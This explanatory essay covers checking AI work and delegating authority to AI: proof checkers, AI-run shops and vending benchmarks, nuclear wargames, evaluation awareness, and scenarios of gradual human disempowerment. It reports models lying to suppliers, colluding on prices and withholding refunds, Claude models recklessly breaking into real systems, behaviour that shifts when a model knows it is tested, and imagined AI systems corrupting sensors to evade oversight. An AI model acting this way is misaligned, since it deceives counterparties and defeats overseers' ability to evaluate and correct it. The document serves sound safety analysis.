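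There is little to read for the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the relevant lines one clause at a time. For example, the statement has to exclude −2, −4 and every other negative even number, because the zeta function equals zero at those points and the statement would otherwise be false.

Other theorems need much more reading. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results the same month. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had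 not said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume it.

A written proof can also differ from the version a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not match the written proof. Anyone reading the written proof would be reading an argument that no machine had checked.

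### Why most decisions have no proof checker

A proof checker needs an exact statement, rules that everyone accepts, and an answer that follows from those rules alone. Few decisions in government or business have all three. A proof checker could have confirmed that Robodebt's software divided every annual income by 26 correctly, but not that a particular student earned the same amount every fortnight, which was a fact about the world, or that the government should treat people this way.

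Suppose a health authority asks an AI whether to close a small hospital. The answer depends on forecasts of how many patients would travel elsewhere, and on how much extra travel is acceptable in return for more experienced surgeons. Officials could write a formula that settles these questions, and software could then prove that closing the hospital gives the highest score, but residents who opposed the closure would then object to the formula. Software can still check parts of the decision, such as whether the budget adds up or whether the new rota assigns a nurse to two places at once.

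Results in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics but easier to check than those in the hospital. Researchers can repeat an experiment and compare the scores, but they have no exact definition of an aligned model, so they cannot use a proof checker to verify that a model is aligned.

### How a computer science conference adapted

Academic conferences have a more ordinary version of the problem, because reviewers have to read papers that AI helped to write. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, the committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining each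 paper. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The limit prevents a few people from flooding the reviewers, but it does not control the total number of submissions. In November 2026 the public list contained 1,665, about twice as many as the 800 or so at earlier conferences. The video rule makes authors spend time understanding their work before reviewers spend time judging it. It also addresses whether anyone can explain the result, which a proof checker does not. An author could still read out a script that an AI wrote, so live questions would be a better test, but they would take more of the reviewers' time.

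STOC can slow its authors down with little harm, because publishing a theorem a year late rarely hurts anyone. But an AI company that made its researchers explain every change their agents proposed might fall behind a competitor that did not.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

Companies that cannot read everything their agents write will have to rely partly on other AI systems to summarise or review it. At Lermen's ratio of 10,000 to 1, a summary would reduce a 100,000-word book to ten words. The person or system writing the summary therefore largely determines what managers know. Managers can reduce the risk of being misled by checking a random sample of summaries against the full records, though a sample can miss errors.

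Google DeepMind has proposed using cheap monitors that pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. This saves money, but a cheap monitor won't pass on a case it is confidently wrong about. Lermen makes the more basic objection that the plan requires a reliable and aligned AI overseer, which alignment research is still trying to produce. Evaluators also find recent models harder to monitor than earlier ones.

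An AI reviewer can be useful without being fully trustworthy if its findings are easy to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, people using various AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. A mathematician can check an AI's objection by reading the line in question, but a report of no problems gives them nothing comparable to examine.

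Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose AI researchers make 1,000 errors, and each AI reviewer independently catches 90% of those that reach it. Three reviewers in a row leave 100, then 10, then 1. Now suppose 200 of the errors come from a misconception that the reviewers share because they are copies of the same model. All three miss those 200, so about 201 errors remain. If a company tests these reviewers with errors that people have invented, the test may miss the shared misconception too. Mistakes that its AI researchers made and people later found would make a better test.

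Even proof checkers can accept false proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known puzzle about sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. A third-party checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Another, nanoda, did not have it, but an older version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug.

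Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, still thinks independent checkers work, because the disproof needed two separate bugs to get past both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda. The nanoda developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof. The record so far gives Paulson some reason for doubt, but this case is also a reason to keep checkers up to date.

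Lean's developers responded partly by having AI build a better checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision from the engineer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche's design cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, so trusting con-leche still requires trusting the original kernel. To guard against faults in the software that runs con-leche, Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language and then proved that the translation followed the same method.

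Both versions later accepted the Riemann proof, so Claude had helped to write both the proof and two of its checkers. That would be worrying if people had only Claude's assurance that the checkers worked. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But trust in the result does not depend on Claude's good behaviour, because checkers that people wrote also accepted the proof.

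## Trials that put general-purpose AI in charge

A proof checker can't confirm that a shop has stocked the right drinks or that a customer deserves a refund, so the most direct way to learn whether a general-purpose AI can run a whole operation is to let it try. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and, in simulation, countries with nuclear weapons. Some of these models worked for weeks or months, chose their own steps, and dealt with people who were trying to cheat them, whereas the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS picks from a short list of manoeuvres and has authority for about half a minute.

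### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to the first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

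Claudius lost money, largely because it agreed too readily to customers' requests. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It announced a plan to end discount codes, then brought them back within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what triggered this.

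Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase. Newer versions of Claude ran it, with access to customer records, a web browser and what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A person still checked every purchase, because Claudius could not pay for anything itself.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. AI reviewers may likewise share the blind spots of the AI researchers they check. Procedures helped more than the manager did. Once Claudius had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting them, its prices rose and its promises became realistic.

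Claudius was still easy to mislead. It was willing to agree on a price for onions months in advance, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. It tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on a name for the AI manager, it declared that an employee had been elected the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system. According to Futurism, their version started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

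The second phase shows that such a business can improve quickly. The exact reason is unclear because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

### A shop and a café

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with agents making all the business decisions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is encouraging, but it came after only two weeks.

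A shop in San Francisco has done worse. Its manager, an agent called Luna that runs on Claude, received $100,000 and a company credit card. The shop opened in April 2026. Five months later the balance was $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision was easy to defend, but Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had needed a reminder of the policy it wrote itself.

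The people in the shop did much of the managing. A clerk, Felix Carson, said it was almost like running the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Carson sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking Carson to remove it. A visiting reporter complained that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. This arrangement differs from the drift argument, in which people keep legal authority while machines gain effective control, because Luna had the title of manager but the staff had much of the control. The staff may have prevented worse mistakes, so the shop's losses are weak evidence about how Luna would do alone.

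### A simulated year in business

Simulation lets researchers repeat a trial under similar conditions. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model is scored on its bank balance at the end.

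The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with earlier ones from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The balances are averages over several solo runs. Some of the conduct occurred in a separate "arena" version, where several models run competing machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
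|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times but lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Promised a refund and withheld it, and fixed a price with a rival |

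Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower figures.

The models were to some extent following their instructions, under which only the final balance mattered. Wiener's bottle factory had the same fault, a goal that left out something its owner cared about. But the goal can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra was given the same goal, earned the most of the six and did not lie.

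The cartels were also more explicit than the collusion that Dou and colleagues found among simulated traders. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

In November Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with $16,484. Claude Fable 5.2, which led general rankings of AI models that month, came twelfth with $9,628. It knew it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only orders too small for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought reluctance to take risks explained only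 part of the poor result. If suspicion explained the rest, Fable 5.2 might do better in a real business, but the benchmark cannot measure that.

### The Remote Labor Index

Running a business also involves producing work that customers will pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

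That is a sixteenfold rise in just over a year, but the index measures separate projects that somebody else has already defined. Suppose an operation depends on five such projects in a row, each succeeding independently with a probability of 41.3%. The chance that all five succeed is

0.413⁵ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1%. A good manager would notice a failed project and order it again, and the index does not test that skill. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for employees.

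### Models as national leaders

In wargame experiments, language models lead countries through imaginary crises. The experiments are partly studies of how AI might advise real leaders, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024) reported that all five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

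Two years later, Kenneth Payne of King's College London got more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Models led two fictional nuclear powers and could announce one intention and act on another. According to New Scientist, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes some 760,000 words of reasoning, in which the models assessed each other's trustworthiness and attempted deception and intimidation.

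The two studies used different games, so they don't show that models became more aggressive between 2024 and 2026. Payne's began with two nuclear powers already in a crisis, so nuclear use was an obvious option from the start. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) tried to find out what the escalation depends on by running their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The answer is still unknown. The model's training, its instructions, the rules of the game or the list of permitted moves could each be responsible.

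One way to separate these causes is to change a single element. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of nine rounds of rising pressure and asks for the tenth move, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only the language of the prompt varies. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so the study presents the decision as a move in an academic game. A model that chooses to launch in the game might refuse to do so in reality.

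An AI's decisions can also depend heavily on which countries are involved. In an informal test for *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on its own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. It chose to strike in 27 of 32 cases when the civilians on the other side were Chinese, 21 when they were from a fictional country, and none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. Many wargames use fictional countries to avoid real politics, and Fitoussi's test suggests that their results may not carry over to real countries.

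Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that when a language model also judges what happens in a game, its wording determines both what a leader attempts and what counts as the result. Matlin concludes that wargames can expose a model's failures but cannot show that it is safe to use. This is a fair conclusion to draw from all these studies, because a launch in a game reveals a possible problem, but a model that holds back may have done so because it recognised that it was in a game.

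A newer benchmark avoids some of these difficulties by asking policy questions instead of simulating a crisis. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announces the benchmark, a joint project with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The accompanying paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Answers to policy questions are easier to compare, but they are a less direct measure of how a model would act if it had power of its own.

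### Reckless conduct and test awareness

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) provides some of the most serious evidence about conduct. It examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

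The false instructions explain part of this, and a person in a fire drill would also take some alarms less seriously. But the models had evidence that the supposed drill was real and gave it too little weight. Testers have usually worried that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. These cases suggest that a model used to tests may also mistake real situations for tests and act carelessly in them.

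The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Testing worked as intended here, because it revealed the faults before the public could use the model, but the case provides no evidence about faults that do not appear in tests.

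There is direct but tentative evidence that recent models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task on which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same change made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the figures come from a single task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

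Anthropic's investigators also use tools that read a model's internal activity to look for awareness of being tested, and a judge decides whether that awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a good audit result is hard to interpret.

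### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later joined Anthropic, described a deeper difficulty in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). It is hard to know how someone will behave when they have power over you if you have only seen them without it. He gives the example of Shakespeare's King Lear, who hands his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, only for them to turn on him once they have it. An AI may likewise behave well while people can correct it and differently when they can't.

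Karnofsky treated this as separate from outright deception, which he called the Lance Armstrong problem after the cyclist who hid his drug use for years. Lear's daughters may have been lying all along, but the problem can arise without lying. An AI could cooperate sincerely under supervision and then, once in charge, meet situations its training never prepared it for, so even a perfect lie detector would not settle the matter.

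Researchers have options that Lear lacked. They can copy an AI, run it thousands of times, look for warning signs in its internal activity, and place it in a simulation where it seems to be in control. The simulation works only if the AI takes it seriously, and Fable 5.2 recognised even a vending machine benchmark as a simulation. Voters face a similar problem, since they cannot be sure how a candidate will behave in office. But they can usually vote the candidate out, and a lasting transfer of power to AI would remove that protection.

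### What trials can establish

Trials are good at measuring competence. If an agent makes a profit in most of a hundred varied runs, it can probably run that kind of business. The result would be more useful if the trial also compared the agent with a human manager given the same money and location, and recorded every time people stepped in.

Showing that an AI manager is reliable takes far more evidence. Suppose a manager makes 20 consequential decisions a day. A month's trial covers 600 and, as with the first 600 patients in Utah's acne pilot, a spotless record would be compatible with a disaster rate of one in 200. At that rate, a year of 7,300 decisions would include about 36 disasters. For a 95% chance of a year without any, the rate must be below about one in 142,000. Showing that the rate is that low, with 95% confidence, would take about 427,000 decisions without a disaster, or 58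 years of running the shop. Andon Labs could run 58 shops for a year instead, but only if they faced a realistic range of problems and the model stayed the same throughout, whereas Project Vend used at least three versions of Claude in its first year.

Loyalty, in the sense of staying aligned when nobody can enforce it, is different again, because more trials may add nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI would misuse lasting power, and that such an AI would behave perfectly in every trial. A loyal AI would pass too, so after 100 good trials the chance is still 10%. Now suppose a disloyal AI slips up in 1% of trials. It gets through all 100 with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and the chance that an AI with a clean record is disloyal falls to

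(0.1 × 0.37) ÷ (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04,

or 4%. Long trials are therefore informative about loyalty only if disloyalty sometimes shows under supervision. Varied trials that an AI cannot easily recognise make this more likely, which is a reason to use ordinary work as well as benchmarks.

Utah's acne pilot removes human review in steps, and a business could similarly raise the amount its agent can spend without approval from $100 to $1,000 and then $10,000. Each stage would show how the agent behaves with somewhat more power, while a failure would still be affordable. A change in behavior that appeared only at the higher limits would be valuable evidence on Karnofsky's question.

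A staged trial cannot test the last step, in which people give up the power to end the AI's control, because the AI remains under human supervision as long as people can end the trial. An organisation could avoid that step by renewing the AI's authority for a limited time at each review, but it would then still be delegating.

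## How many separate delegations could add up to a loss of human influence

An organisation that renews its AI's authority every year can decide not to renew it. If every company, ministry and army delegates this way, each can still decline to renew, but one that does so alone may lose customers, revenue or wars to the others. People could then lose influence over society as a whole, even though no organisation had given up control of its own machines. Since 2019, several researchers have described how this might happen, and they disagree on whether it would require an AI that seeks power.

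### Christiano's failure stories

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, described two routes to catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first starts with a gap between what institutions can measure and what people want. A campaign can discover by trial and error what makes Bob vote for Alice, but Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

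Institutions therefore give AI measurable substitutes for their real goals. A police force, for example, tries to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. Later, hiding failures and suppressing complaints becomes the easiest way to improve the figures. People notice and choose better measures, until society grows too complicated for them to work out what those would be. They then give that job to AI too, and judge it by yet another measure. Eventually these measures shape society more than people's intentions do, and reforms fail because millions of systems are working towards other targets. None of this requires an AI to seek power. People may be getting richer for much of this time, so they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

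The second route does need AI that seeks power. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, so good results don't rule out power-seeking. Such systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a series of failures, and the power-seeking systems stop cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect. Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems like this.

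In another story, published in 2021, Christiano imagined a society that fixes every problem it notices. AI runs factories, investment and military procurement, and people who can't follow its reasoning judge it by results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game the drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city look normal. People respond with corrected training data and more auditors, cameras and satellites, and for a long time this works. But machines eventually design and build the sensors too, and people can't tell real warnings from false ones. In the end the systems corrupt the sensors so that the reports stay perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

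The AI in the 2021 story has learned to keep bad news out of the reports, and it wants power only because seizing control is a way to do that. Christiano did not present this as the most likely future, because he assumed that alignment was harder, and society more competent, than he expected.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put the trouble in the trade between companies. The "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) develops as follows:

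1. Companies buy AI software that recommends more profitable decisions, then let it manage their staff directly.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so most of them automate.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade increasingly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow.
4. They sell people good products at very low prices, so courts find no harm to act on.
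5. Their activity gradually stops benefiting people, who by then depend on them too heavily to shut them down.
6. They use up farmland, water or oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and both versions ended the same way. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing or closing one company would not change the competition among the rest. This outcome can occur without any AI seeking power, but only if the companies' goals differ from what people want.

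Christiano questioned that last condition in the discussion that followed. If each company's AI really serves its shareholders, he asked, why would it stop giving them anything? He also thought that competition would punish generosity only very slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time everyone else is 10,000 times richer, the generous owner's share of the total has changed by a factor of

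10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

The owner has lost less than a third of that share (Christiano's rough figure was half) and is still thousands of times richer than before.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a board at first meets often with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them. It would prefer that every company slow down, but it can't arrange that with its competitors. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Much of their dispute is about what to call the problem, but they also disagree about the remedy. Christiano would work on making each AI faithful to its user, while Critch would work on helping companies and countries reach agreements.

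### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to society as a whole. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well so far. The first is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that they depend on people for labour, taxes, attention and consent, which limits how badly the systems can treat them. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state or an economy that could do without people.

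| System | Why it needs people now | How AI could weaken the need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work, and their wages pay for most of what it produces | AI does the work, so people lose their main source of spending power |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them | AI systems write, select and pass on ideas |
| State | It relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate | AI companies pay the taxes, and machines do the policing and administration |

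In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over the complex work too. AI is cheap to copy, and employers pay no social security contributions for it. People and companies may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make replacement more likely.

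Their example from culture is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. What users and journalists wrote about it became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It lasted partly because machines reproduce it easily, whereas older ideas had to appeal to people to spread.

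Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be comfortable or even rich, but they control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. At the extreme, this could lead to human extinction. All of this could happen just through companies, governments and individuals following their own incentives, without a sudden advance in technology or an AI that seeks power.

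The process could begin while people are still doing much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If the assistants move the teams' work away from the members' own values, and the teams still win because they are faster, the economy will increasingly reflect values that nobody on the teams holds.

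The three systems can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can also make things worse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both public attitudes and the law. Even a successful correction shifts the problem to another system. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on its goodwill at a time when it has less need of them.

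### A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers

A state's budget is a good place to follow this in detail. Suppose a training programme costs $5 billion and raises workers' earnings by $20 billion over their careers. If the state takes 35% of earnings in tax, it gets back

0.35 × 20 = $7 billion,

so the programme pays for itself. Now suppose that AI does most of the work, and the same programme raises earnings by only $4 billion. The state gets back $1.4 billion. If spending the $5 billion on power lines for data centres would bring in $7 billion from AI companies, the finance ministry has a reason to prefer the power lines, even if nobody in it wishes workers any harm.

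The government's other relationships change too. A general strike used to stop production and tax payments, but now it does the state little harm. The state has more to fear from one large AI company threatening to move abroad. People who have lost their wages live on state payments, which a government can reduce. If machines also do most of the policing, the government has less reason to worry that officers will refuse to break up a protest.

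Elections continue throughout, so voters could still insist on the training programme. The chain therefore also needs a link that makes elections less effective, such as company money in politics or news selected by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues have arguments for this link but no direct evidence.

The theory's closest real example is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and tends to be less answerable to its citizens. Political scientists dispute how much of that is due to the oil. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its people heavily. An established democracy may hold up better than the theory predicts. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its workers.

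The state might also fail to replace the lost taxes. In the economic model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), most of the lasting profit from automation comes from intellectual property, which companies can easily move between countries. Ordinary corporate tax reaches almost none of that profit, and a tax on robots falls on machines that earn little more than a normal return. A levy on AI revenue, or on payments sent abroad, reaches more of it. A country that uses foreign AI and keeps its old tax system could therefore become too poor to support people who have lost their jobs. Changing the tax system early would prevent that, but the state would still depend on AI for its income.

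### Would ownership, votes and honest advisers protect people?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, published the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that wages may disappear, but expects people to keep owning the machines. The income from AI would then go to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours put a similar argument to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, who agreed that such protections were worth setting up.

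Ownership protects only people who own something. Suppose the poorer half of households receive 15% of a country's income, mostly as wages, and own 3% of its capital. If AI triples the economy from 100 to 300 and all income goes to owners of capital, these households' income falls by 40%, from 15 (15% of 100) to 9 (3% of 300), unless the state redistributes. Davidson agrees that wealth would become highly concentrated but argues that people would still hold it.

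Kulveit replied that this requires more of the state, which enforces property rights and collects taxes. Unlike a worker, a person who lives entirely on investments can't earn back lost savings. Nominal ownership may also mean little. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has hardly any say in how the government spends it. One reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded one and overthrew another. The objection is fair, because people with formal power tend to notice when they are losing it and often fight to keep it.

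Davidson's strongest objection is that the people who lead the main AI companies and the governments of the United States and China should be able to agree on a way to avoid losing control, since there are only a few dozen of them. If alignment has succeeded, each of them can ask a truthful superintelligence what will happen, and it will warn them that they are about to lose control. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

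Kulveit thinks this overestimates how far leaders control their organisations. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and might refuse to help a citizen, or even a minister, who wanted to dismantle the institution. If the AI served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that some leaders might knowingly accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a century and left everything to AI afterwards.

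Good advice also helps only people who want it and can act on it. Climate scientists have clearly warned governments for decades, and governments have done much less than the warnings call for. In trying to make the best case for the paper, Davidson imagined people choosing AI systems that played down the risks and treating anyone who preferred honest ones as a snob.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* proposed a technical solution: if AI is corrigible, meaning that it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, people can also correct the drift. This would deal with Christiano's 2021 story, in which the systems hide problems from the people in charge. It would do less about the state budget above, where the AI hides nothing and the finance ministry doesn't want to correct it.

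So honest advisers would probably protect powerful people better than everybody else. That leaves Kaczynski's other scenario, in which a tiny elite keeps control. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether the elite would eventually lose control too, but most people would have lost their influence either way.

### How strongly competition pushes

In all these accounts, competition makes people delegate more than they would like. The strength of this pressure depends on what human oversight costs and how much a company can afford. Suppose human review adds 2% to a company's costs, and its competitors stop doing human review and cut their prices to match. A company that used to make a 10% profit can keep its reviewers and earn less, but one that used to make 1% has to dismiss them or close. The law can remove this pressure within a country by requiring every company to use human review. Financial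 regulators did something similar when they required all brokers to have pre-trade limits.

Human jobs might disappear suddenly even if AI improves steadily. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how firms combine people and machines. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. Under others, the economy has already divided into human-only and machine-only firms, and a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only firms all at once. Suppose human-only firms can make a product for $10 and machine-only firms can make it for $10.10. If the machine-only firms' costs fall by 2%, to about $9.90, they can charge less than the human-only firms and win every customer who cares only about price. A government that waited for human employment to decline before acting could have very little warning.

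Competition between countries is harder to control. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries have to follow. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would also undermine their own proposals, which include compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. Each proposal would reduce wealth somewhat, giving companies a reason to evade it and other countries a reason not to adopt it. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

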